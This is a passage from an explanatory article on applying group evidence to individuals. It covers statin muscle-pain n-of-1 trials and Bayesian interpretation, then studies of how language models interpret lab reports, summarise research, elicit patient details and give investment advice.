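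Researchers can narrow these intervals by adding assumptions. Wu and colleagues mention a 2025 work in which Bodik and colleagues do this for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, by assuming a correlation between the potential outcomes. That assumption has to come from outside the trial.

### Asking the right question

An advisor therefore has to know whether the man with the deadly disease is asking "Will it help me?" or "What should I do?" To answer the first question, researchers would need the survival rates with and without the drug, data on how people who chose for themselves fared, and any known way the drug could kill. From the trial alone, the best answer is that the drug has a 28 to 49 percent chance of saving him and a chance of up to 21 percent of killing him. With a treatment he could start and stop repeatedly, he could also experiment on himself,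 but that isn't possible when the outcome is death.

To answer the second question, researchers would have to find the survival rates among people who match the man on the traits that change the drug's effect. He would have to say how he feels about the side effects and whether he would mind being killed by the drug much more than dying of the disease. If he wouldn't, and nothing else is known about him, the trial is enough to show that he should take the drug.

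An advisor who confuses the two questions can mislead him. Suppose he asks whether to take the drug, and the advisor says it might save him, kill him or make no difference. He may conclude that the evidence is too weak to act on, although taking the drug more than doubles his chance of survival. If he instead asks whether the drug will help him, and the advisor says there is a 28 percent chance, he will think the other 72 percent is the chance that it makes no difference, when some of it may be the chance that it kills him.

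## Is the statin causing my muscle pain? Testing on the asker

Someone whose legs ache on a statin can compare how they feel with and without the drug, which the man with the deadly disease couldn't do. Suppose the asker is a 66-year-old woman who recently started a moderate dose of atorvastatin, a common statin. Her thighs began to ache within ten days. The ache went away when she stopped the tablets and came back when she started them again. She wants to know whether the statin is the cause.

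### One report in fifteen

*Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 trials that compared a statin with a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who was taking which. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1 percent of people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6 percent on a placebo. The excess arose almost entirely in the first year, when statins raised the rate of reports by 7 percent, or about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people.

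So for every 107 reports in the statin group that year, there would have been 100 anyway. The share that the statin caused is

(1.07 − 1)/1.07 ≈ 1/15.

On intensive doses it is about 1 in 10. On moderate doses there was no excess after the first year, so an ache that starts in the third year very probably has another cause. (Like the number needed to treat, this share is exact only if the drug never has the opposite effect, which here would mean preventing muscle pain.)

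The asker is already in pain and wants to know whether the statin is causing it, so the figure she needs from this analysis is 1 in 15. A differently worded question could easily get her the wrong number. A worker asked "How common is muscle pain on statins?" will answer 27 percent, and one asked "How often do statins cause muscle pain in the first year?" will answer about 1 percent.

The 1 in 15 figure applies only to ordinary aches. In rare cases, statins cause serious muscle damage, which doctors recognize from symptoms together with a steep rise in the blood level of an enzyme called creatine kinase. Statins caused about two thirds of the first-year cases of such damage among people taking them. If a blood test showed that rise, relying on the 1 in 15 figure would be dangerous, because the statin would be a much more likely cause.

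The asker could object that she isn't a typical trial participant. The trials excluded anyone known to have had a serious reaction to a statin, although most did not try to exclude people with milder complaints. She has also tested this on herself, and the pain came and went with the tablets. And if the statin causes 1 in 15 of these aches, hers may be one of them.

Her experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and they would often have improved anyway. They tend to restart it when they feel well, so any change is likely to be for the worse. She also knew when she was taking the tablets, and expecting a side effect can bring it on (the nocebo effect).

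### Twelve bottles

A British trial called SAMSON dealt with both problems (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*). It enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Most had tried at least two statins, and none intended to restart. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained atorvastatin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty, in random order. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable, and could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable. Forty-nine people completed all 12 months.

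| Contents of the bottle | Average symptom score | Months when people stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 17.2% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 21.6% |

The participants were right that they felt worse on statins. But they also felt worse on the placebo, and the gap of 0.9 points between the two kinds of tablet could easily be chance. The share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appeared on the placebo, which the researchers call the nocebo ratio, was

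(15.4 − 8.0)/(16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9.

The empty bottles made this calculation possible. Without them, similar scores on the statin and the placebo could have meant that people ached all the time, whatever they took.

SAMSON also shows how little the asker can learn from stopping and restarting. Symptoms rose when people started tablets and eased when they stopped, but neither change distinguished the statin from the placebo. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50 percent of occasions when people stopped the statin, and on 60 percent when they stopped the placebo. The return of her ache is therefore some evidence that taking tablets brings it on, but almost none that the statin itself does, so her chance stays at roughly 1 in 15.

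Participants discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. Of the 25 who decided against restarting, 18 cited side effects. The pain is real whatever causes it, and a person who learns that hers is a nocebo effect may still hurt when she takes the tablets. SAMSON had no comparison group that got advice without the trial, so we can't tell how many people restarted because of the experiment itself.

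The ratio of 0.9 is also an average over a group. Howard and colleagues planned to calculate one for each participant, but some people had the same or fewer symptoms on the statin than on nothing, which made the denominator zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −62 to 67. The daily charts are more informative. One person had hardly any symptoms in any month, and another had intense symptoms throughout. A third had extreme symptoms as soon as the second and third statin months began, but not in the first, and then withdrew. The statin may have caused those symptoms, but it is hard to be sure from so few months.

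### Seventeen people who felt worse

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial called StatinWISE. It recruited 200 patients from general practices in England and Wales who had stopped, or were considering stopping, a statin because of muscle symptoms. Each patient was to take six two-month courses of tablets, three of atorvastatin and three of placebo, in random order. Patients rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 on each of the last seven days of every course.

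The analysis covered the 151 people who provided scores on both kinds of tablet. Their average score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo. After allowing for people who completed different numbers of courses, the estimated difference was −0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14, so any average harm was probably small. Eighty people withdrew, 18 because of intolerable muscle symptoms during a statin course and 13 during a placebo course. Of the 113 who reviewed their own results at the end, 74 had restarted statins or intended to.

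Seventeen of the 113 had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. Nine of them planned to restart anyway. The statin may not have hurt any of the 17, however. If people's average scores vary by about 1.2 points from one course to the next for unrelated reasons, about 15 percent would score at least a point worse on the statin even if it affected nobody, and 17 out of 113 is 15 percent.

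Stephen Senn, Dawid's coauthor, has long warned against reading such differences as facts about patients. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, gives the example of a headache trial in which 60 percent of people are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50 percent after a placebo. Researchers often call the 60 percent "responders" and look for a gene that sets them apart. But because each person in an ordinary trial gets only one treatment, the result would be the same whether paracetamol worked for everyone 60 percent of the time or for 60 percent of people every time. If it works for everyone some of the time, no gene sets the responders apart.

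Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of the same drug. Fourteen responded only to the higher dose, which is unsurprising, but eight responded only to the lower one. Drugs don't normally work that way, so patients' responses most likely varied from one occasion to another.

Senn proposes comparing the drug with a placebo in each person at least twice. If the people who did better on the drug the first time also do better the second time, its effect really differs between people, and it makes sense to ask why. If the first comparison doesn't predict the second, there is no point searching for responders. StatinWISE repeated the comparison enough times for this check, since each person who finished had three courses of the statin and three of the placebo.

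Repeating the test estimates the drug's average effect on the asker over many occasions, but still doesn't reveal its effect on any particular day. The average is taken over her own months instead of over other people, and it is probably more useful than a single day's effect to someone deciding whether to take a tablet every day for years.

### How to read a trial of one

SAMSON and StatinWISE were sets of n-of-1 trials, in which one person alternates between treatments in random order. *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (Senn, 2024) describes a common design in which treatment periods come in pairs and a random draw decides which treatment comes first in each pair. The random order prevents her from taking the statin only when she already feels well. The pairing helps keep slow changes, such as a knee that gets worse over the winter, from making one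 treatment look worse.

The effect of one treatment can last into the next period, which statisticians call carry-over. Senn advises leaving enough time for it to fade and, if necessary, measuring only toward the end of each period, as StatinWISE did. The analyst then subtracts one score in each pair from the other and averages the differences.

Suppose the asker completes four pairs of months. If the statin makes no difference, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that the statin month will be the worse one in all four pairs. Suppose also that if the statin is the cause, the statin month has a 9 in 10 chance of being the worse one in each pair. Before the test, the chance that the statin was causing her pain was 1 in 15, or odds of 1 to 14. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much more likely her result is if the statin is the cause than if it isn't.

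| Pairs in which the statin month was worse | Probability if the statin is the cause | Probability if it isn't | Chance that the statin is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 43% |
| 3 | 29% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 or fewer | 5% | 69% | 0.5% |

Two or fewer bad statin months would nearly rule out the drug, but even four out of four would leave another cause slightly more likely than the statin. A worker who saw only her diary would probably take four out of four as close to proof. On an intensive dose, where the starting chance is 1 in 10, the same result would raise the chance that the statin is to blame to 54 percent. The table doesn't account for how much worse each month was, and large, steady differences would be stronger evidence.

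To estimate the size of an effect for one person, analysts can take a weighted average of the personal result and the group result, much as in the blood pressure example. Senn illustrates this with simulated data on 12 asthma patients, most of whom compare two treatments three times. On average, patients can force 195 mL more air out of their lungs in one second with treatment B than with treatment A, and their own results range from 50 to 348 mL. Most of that spread is random variation from one comparison to the next. With Senn's figures, the personal result gets a weight of only about 0.14 for a patient with three comparisons, so the best estimates range from about 174 to 216 mL.

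More repetitions raise that weight. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, write that a doctor who can't experiment on a patient should use the group's result, but that after an extremely long series of comparisons in one patient, other people's experience hardly matters.

A patient who tests herself with no data from others cannot reliably estimate from three comparisons how much her results vary by chance. Her confidence interval would therefore typically be more than twice as wide as one that used the variation in all 12 patients. Senn suggests using earlier patients' data to estimate the variation, even if the estimate of the effect uses only her own.

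### What a person can't test

According to Araujo and colleagues, n-of-1 trials generally require a long-term condition and a reversible effect. The outcome also has to appear soon after treatment starts and occur often enough to compare periods. Muscle pain that begins within days of starting a statin and fades within days of stopping it is close to ideal for such a trial.

Heart attacks meet none of the conditions for this kind of test. The 60-year-old man who asked whether to take a statin had a ten-year risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the calculator. During a year of alternating between a statin and a placebo, he would have at most about a 1 percent chance of a heart attack or stroke, and he could learn almost nothing about the drug from one event. Short periods on the statin would also miss most of the benefit, which Reith and colleagues say is about twice as large in each later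 year as in the first.

He could test how far a statin lowers his own LDL cholesterol. This would improve his estimate of the benefit, but he would still have to rely on trials in other people, which found that each reduction of 1 mmol/L prevents about a quarter of heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked arteries. Similarly, the woman with aching thighs can test on herself whether the statin causes her pain, but she has to estimate its benefit from group data.

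The two statin trials also don't cover every case of muscle pain. SAMSON enrolled only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks of taking a statin. Someone whose pain takes months to develop would need much longer test periods. Both trials tested only one statin at one dose, 20 mg a day. Patients also can't normally get matching placebo tablets, though Herrett and colleagues suggest that doctors could offer ready-made packs.

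### Language models that suggest what to test

An n-of-1 trial can compare only a few treatments, and Konigorski and colleagues propose using an AI model trained on population data to choose them. The model would rank treatments for a patient, the patient would test the promising ones, and the system would use Bayes' rule to combine the results with its starting estimate. Patients could test supplements and changes in habits on their own, but would need a clinician's oversight to test common medicines. For surgery or chemotherapy, the model could only generate ideas for ordinary trials.

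Their example is an invented patient, Alice, who has migraines on 12 days a month. The model estimates the probability that each of four treatments is the best: 32 percent for regular sleep, 30 percent for magnesium, 23 percent for caffeine reduction and 15 percent for the drug propranolol. Only regular sleep and magnesium pass the 25 percent threshold, so Alice compares those two and a placebo over six two-week periods. At the end, the system might estimate a 90 percent probability that magnesium prevents at least two of her migraine days a month.

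Alice's test would be less decisive than the example suggests. She spends only two periods on each option. If she has an independent 40 percent chance of migraine each day, chance alone would typically shift a comparison between two options by about four days a month, twice the improvement she is looking for. The 90 percent would therefore depend heavily on the model's starting estimate. She would also know when she was keeping regular hours, so a placebo tablet couldn't separate the effect of sleep from the effect of her expectations. Her trial can expose a bad suggestion, but if the model wrongly ranks propranolol low, she won't test it, so the trial can't correct that mistake.

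Konigorski and colleagues report no trial of the combined system, and the numbers for Alice are made up. For the first half, Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, had language models propose treatments for individual patients, but assessed the proposals only with computer models of the outcomes. They acknowledge that such models have failed to generalize to new combinations of patient and treatment. SAMSON and StatinWISE support the second half by showing that patients can complete single-patient experiments and that many find the results useful. But in both trials, researchers chose the drug and the participants already suspected it, so neither is evidence that a language model would choose well.

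## What does my laboratory report mean? Language models applying medical evidence

Far more people ask a language model what their test results mean than which treatments to test on themselves. Suppose a 70-year-old man with fatty liver disease has had routine blood tests and wonders whether his liver is badly scarred. His report has about thirty lines, including two liver enzymes, AST at 30 and ALT at 36 units per liter, and a platelet count of 200 billion per liter. Most laboratories would report all three as normal.

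Doctors combine these numbers with the patient's age in a score called FIB-4:

FIB-4 = (age × AST)/(platelets × √ALT) = (70 × 30)/(200 × 6) = 1.75.

Advanced liver scarring is unlikely when a FIB-4 score is below 1.3. Between 1.3 and 2.67, the usual next step is a scan that measures liver stiffness. But the score rises with age even in healthy people, so for patients over 65 doctors commonly use 2.0 instead of 1.3. By that cutoff, the man's score of 1.75 puts him at low risk, and he only needs another blood test in a year or more. A worker who received only the subquestion "What does a FIB-4 of 1.75 mean?" would probably recommend the scan.

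A language model could go wrong with this man in several ways. He might not mention the fatty liver, leaving the model with only normal results. The model might have his age and diagnosis but omit the rule for people over 65. Or it might rely on a summary of the rule that leaves out the age limit. Each mistake needs a different remedy, and most tests of medical AI can detect only one or two of them.

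### From multiple choice to a full printout

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what models do once they have the facts. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, contains 1,536 items at three levels, written by physicians in China.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
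| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline's recommendation | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A short case with a stated question and every fact needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A complete laboratory report, a little background and no stated question | 0.182–0.447 |

For the man with fatty liver disease, a guideline question might be which FIB-4 cutoff applies to patients over 65. A standardized scenario would give his age, diagnosis and blood values in a few sentences, followed by the question of how likely advanced scarring is. In a real-world scenario, the model would get the whole printout, including irrelevant lines, and have to identify scarring as the concern without being told. Zhao and colleagues call this skill evidence activation, as opposed to evidence application, where the question is already given.

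Eight of the systems were general-purpose models: two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Spark X2. The other two, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, were built for medicine. None came from Anthropic or Google.

All ten knew the guidelines. The weakest got 311 of the 319 multiple-choice questions right and the strongest got 318. On the open-ended levels, physicians had broken each ideal answer into separate criteria, weighted them by clinical importance and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. A model's score is

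(points earned on items with no critical error)/(points available on all items).

An answer that earns 8 of 10 points but alters a value from the patient's report therefore counts as 0. By this measure, every model earned less than half of the points on the laboratory reports.

The rankings also changed between levels. OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports with 0.447 but seventh on the standardized scenarios with 0.363. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the standardized scenarios and ninth on the reports. With ten models, these changes could partly be chance, but they are a reason not to choose an advisor by its overall score.

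### What earns a point

Zhao and colleagues divided the criteria for the laboratory reports into six stages. One of their items, like the man's question, is about liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. The examples below are written for his case.

| Stage | What earns points | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Picking out the results that matter | Noting his age, enzymes and platelets | 0.770 |
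| Calculation | Recognizing that a score can be calculated, and getting it right | FIB-4 is 1.75 | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | Stating the rule that covers the case and naming a source for it | Citing a guideline's cutoff of 2.0 for people over 65 | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | Judging whether the rule fits this patient, and drawing the conclusion | He is 70, so advanced scarring is unlikely | 0.366 |
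| Recommendation | Proposing next steps in proportion to the conclusion | Repeat the blood test later, no scan now | 0.160 |
| Avoiding critical errors | Not altering values, misusing cutoffs or contradicting key evidence | Not inventing a scan result | 0.955 |

The models usually picked out the right results, so overlooked facts can't explain most of the lost points. The models scored low on calculation. Current models rarely get arithmetic this simple wrong, so they probably lost most of these points by not calculating at all. Similarly, in the drug example, nobody asked whether the effect differed by age.

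The low score for matching evidence is the hardest to interpret, because the prompts asked the models to interpret a case, not to cite anything. A model that told the man he was at low risk because the higher cutoff applies at his age could still lose matching points for not naming a guideline. All ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which would make little sense if a low matching score meant that they hadn't found the rule. The score for applying evidence, 0.366, is therefore a better guide to how often they used the right rule on the right patient, though it is also low.

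A missing citation can't explain the score of 0.160 for recommendations. Some models may have only interpreted the report, since nobody had asked what to do next. Others may have given sensible advice that wasn't on the physicians' list. GPT-5.6-sol did best, with 0.246.

Critical errors were uncommon. The typical answer seems to have been accurate but to have left out what depended on the patient. A reader would find that omission harder to notice than a false statement.

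### How much of the drop is real?

Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the three levels as a measure of how much ability models lose when they move from books to patients, because the levels differ in format as well as difficulty. A model can pick the right option from a list without being able to produce it unprompted, and the multiple-choice questions also name the guideline.

The format of a test alone can change its results a good deal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to check whether OpenAI's health chatbot recommended the right level of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The chatbot directed more than half of the emergencies to less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in four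 formats with identical medical content, including the original structured prompt and a version in a patient's own words. It concludes that the required answer format affects how models behave, although letting patients write naturally was not a general solution.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) makes a closer comparison by using the same simulated conversations between doctors and patients for two tasks. In the first, the model has to recognize which guideline recommendation appears in the conversation. In the second, the conversation stops just before the doctor applies the recommendation, and the model has to continue it. The model that was weakest at recognition identified 71 percent of the recommendations, while the model that was best at following them, GPT-5, followed 63 percent. There seems to be a gap between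 knowing a guideline and using it, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.975 and 0.447.

Language probably lowered some scores in Med Evidence Bench too. The patients were Chinese, the models answered in Chinese, and most of the sources were Chinese guidelines. A model that relied on an equivalent American guideline might not have received credit. In tests of two models, scores also rose by about 0.058 for each extra 1,000 characters in the answer, so a patient who asks for a detailed interpretation may get a more complete one.

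Physicians don't fully agree on what counts as applying evidence correctly. Three senior physicians graded one model's answers to 159 of the reports, and Zhao and colleagues compared each physician's grades with a reference based on the other two. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was above 0.9 for calculations but only 0.48 to 0.69 for applying evidence. The language model that graded the full benchmark agreed with the physicians' majority about as well as individual physicians agreed with each other, but its agreement was also lowest for applying evidence. No physicians took the test, so we don't know whether a good doctor would score 0.5 or 0.9 on the laboratory reports.

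### Questions without a matching study

Luckily for the man, a rule exists for people his age, but for many combinations of traits there may be no study. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, put 2,972 questions from physicians and researchers to AI systems that search for evidence before answering. A language model then judged whether the retrieved text directly answered the question and whether the answer kept to that text.

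System, a tool that searches published research, met both conditions for 44.6 percent of questions. Perplexity, restricted to academic publications, did so for 21.3 percent of a random subset. A library of studies made from medical records, mostly to answer doctors' earlier questions, did so for 50.1 percent. Most of the researchers worked for Atropos Health, the company that owns this library, so its lead over the others deserves some suspicion.

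Baldwin and colleagues conclude that published sources alone leave about 55 percent of such questions inadequately answered. That figure probably overstates how often the evidence doesn't exist. Of the questions put to both literature systems, only 11 percent got a directly supported answer from both, so each system often missed evidence the other had found. An advisor can't conclude from a failed search alone that nobody has studied people like the asker.

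Baldwin and colleagues gave an answer a yellow badge instead of a green one if it rested entirely on research that was relevant but didn't address the question, such as a trial of the right drug for the right disease in a different population. This intermediate result is the one to watch for, because without the badge the man would see a fluent answer with real references and have no easy way to know that the patients in the cited studies were all under 65.

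### When a summary broadens the claim

Even if a model finds the right study, its summary may apply to more people than the study did. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense or recommended an action. They checked whether the summaries contained such conclusions more often than the original texts did.

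Summaries of the 100 medical abstracts often contained generalized conclusions. The table shows how many texts contained one, first when Peters and Chin-Yee only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
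| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction to be accurate made most of these models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent.

People exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same 100 articles for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more than they did.

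One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking certain other drugs. It had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the result on body mass index.

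The patients are still mentioned, however, as they are in most of the medical examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print. In one, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but kept the words "in adults with obesity." Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as a generalization, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about whom the finding applied to. The study is good evidence that these models broadened claims, but only indirect evidence that they dropped the kind of limit that matters to the 70-year-old man.

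The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with later ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found a related tendency in two leading models to interpret unquantified claims more broadly than scientists may intend. If a model interprets "the score rules out advanced scarring" as true of everyone, nothing would prompt it to add an age limit when it repeats the claim. In a decomposition, the limit would then be missing from every later step.

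### What the patient leaves out

Zhao and colleagues gave every model a complete laboratory report, but someone at home types in whatever seems relevant. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in that situation in a randomized study of 1,298 members of the British public. According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, participants received one of ten medical scenarios, such as a headache after a night out or a new mother's exhaustion, and consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used other sources, mostly internet searches.

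*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers gave the written scenarios directly to the models, they identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and only about 45 percent worked out the right course of action. The control group did just as well as these participants.

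One scenario described bleeding around the brain, with a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, compares two participants given this scenario. One stressed how suddenly the headache had begun, and the chatbot told them to call an ambulance. The other didn't mention the onset and got advice for a migraine or tension headache, such as lying down in a dark room. That advice would be reasonable for most people with a headache.

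Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the 60-point gap largely to incomplete or misrepresented information. But the 34.5 percent describes what participants concluded, so it also counts as failures any participants whose chatbot named the right condition but who settled on another. The headline figures therefore can't show how much of the gap came from details that participants left out.

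Breda and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of missing details, because it scored the model's diagnosis instead of the user's. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. In one, users led the conversation and chose what to mention. In the other four, the chatbot interviewed them about their symptoms before giving its final diagnosis. A diagnosis counted as correct if the chatbot's top five possibilities included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a clinician.

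Interviewing raised accuracy by about 28 percent on average. Even a fixed list of standard questions, asked regardless of what people had already said, beat the user-led conversation. The two versions based on standard questions were right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for the two that let the model choose its questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain suggests that missing details matter a good deal but probably explain only part of the drop that Bean and colleagues found. The studies differ in too many ways to subtract one result from the other. For example, Breda and colleagues' participants had real symptoms, while Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out a script.

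The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested are now old. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its current models are much better at health questions. A larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a language model with internet search and finished in July 2025. Its results would help show whether the finding holds elsewhere.

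### Do newer models ask?

Newer studies give some reason to doubt that language models reliably ask the questions that would make up for a patient's omissions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns each. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the models, and used 40 percent fewer turns. They asked questions that would distinguish one disease from another, such as whether the patient got breathless lying down, while the models tended to run through general screening questions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cancer cases, where the share of the available data that a model requested was the best single predictor of its accuracy, with a correlation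 of 0.69.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues studied the first replies that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to patients in four invented cases. Each case began with a short, harmless-sounding message. One patient wrote about throwing up, perhaps from food poisoning, and later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can be fatal. Another had a sore leg after a long journey, with signs of a blood clot.

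In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. All three suggested treating the sore leg as a muscle strain before asking about clots. None asked the vomiting patient about chronic illnesses or regular medicines. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt," to whom all three models replied first with warning signs and questions. The models seem to ask questions when the first message sounds worrying, but patients whose first message sounds harmless need those questions just as much.

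Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before advising. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave premature advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The instruction did more to make the models ask before advising than to make them ask the decisive question. Four cases, each run once per model and condition, can't establish how common this pattern is.

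Models sometimes answer even when information is obviously missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed the second half of a user's last message. GPT-5.5 responded to one of these messages with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression, without mentioning that important information might be missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed in one case that the message was cut off and answered anyway. Anthropic's Opus made no comparable mistake in the same set of 50. The man's message would be harder for any of them, because "My liver tests are all normal, is my liver OK?" is a complete question.

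### Finding the step that failed

Researchers can separate these failures by running the same case more than once. *Hx2Dx* (2026) compares a model's diagnosis from a complete record with its diagnosis when it has to question the patient and order tests itself. The comparison is meant to show whether weaker models failed to obtain the decisive findings or obtained them and misread them.

The man, or someone helping him, could do much the same with bad advice about his liver. They would first give the model the full report, his age and his diagnosis. If it now classes him as low risk, it had lacked a detail, and better questions would have prevented the mistake. If it still recommends a scan, they could add the rule for patients over 65. If the answer then changes, the model had his details but hadn't applied the right evidence to them.

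If the model has been citing a source for the cutoff of 1.3, they should open it. The guideline may include the age limit that the model's summary left out, in which case more details about the man would not have helped. If the model is given both his age and the correct rule and still recommends the scan, it is failing to use what it was told, a problem researchers have studied more directly in financial advice.

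## How should I invest my savings? Whether chatbots use what the client tells them

Suppose a 61-year-old woman asks a chatbot how to invest $80,000. She describes herself as an aggressive investor, and adds that she will stop working in three years and live on this money until her pension starts. If she put 80 percent in stocks and they fell 40 percent just before she retired, she would lose $25,600. With 30 percent in stocks, she would lose $9,600.

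Financial advisers distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from her ability to bear losses, which depends on her income, her other savings and when she needs the money. This woman is willing to take risks but can't afford the losses. She has mentioned what matters most, unlike the patients who left out a decisive symptom, so the quality of the advice depends on whether the chatbot uses what she said.

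### Which details change the portfolio?

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested this with 1,000 invented clients. Each profile included age, income, savings, debts, dependents, an investment timeline and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. They kept the traits nearly uncorrelated to make it easier to tell which ones affected the advice. This is hard to tell with real clients, because those who are older also tend to have more savings and less time to invest.

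Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, received each profile with a list of 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, stock funds and cryptocurrency, and were asked to divide the client's money among them and explain their choices. Ross and Lo sorted the products into seven classes. For each class, they fitted a simple statistical model that used the client's traits to predict the percentage of money allocated to it. The statistical model for stocks explained 88 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's allocations, so the traits that model relied on probably drove the advice.

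To measure how far the advice depended on a few traits, Ross and Lo turned the weights of the traits in the simple model into shares that add up to 1. They then squared the shares and added them:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

This feature concentration is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four traits matter equally, and 1 if a single trait determines everything. GPT-4o's concentration for stocks was 0.78. About the same value would also result if one trait had a share of 0.88 and three others had 0.04 each (0.88² + 3 × 0.04²). The table shows how much of the weight went to the client's stated risk tolerance.

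| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | under 30% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance had 57 to 88 percent of the weight across most models. Their detailed results suggest that this range fits only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, since the weight of risk tolerance peaked at about 55 percent in the other two. They also note that GPT-5.4 weighted the traits more evenly. The client's readily available money mattered most in GPT-5.4's recommendations for how much cash to hold. In most models, though, income hardly mattered, and age and timeline mattered far less than risk tolerance.

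High concentration isn't always a fault. For tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client was saving for someone's education carried the most weight in all four models. These accounts presumably included the college savings plan on the list, which makes sense only for clients with that goal.

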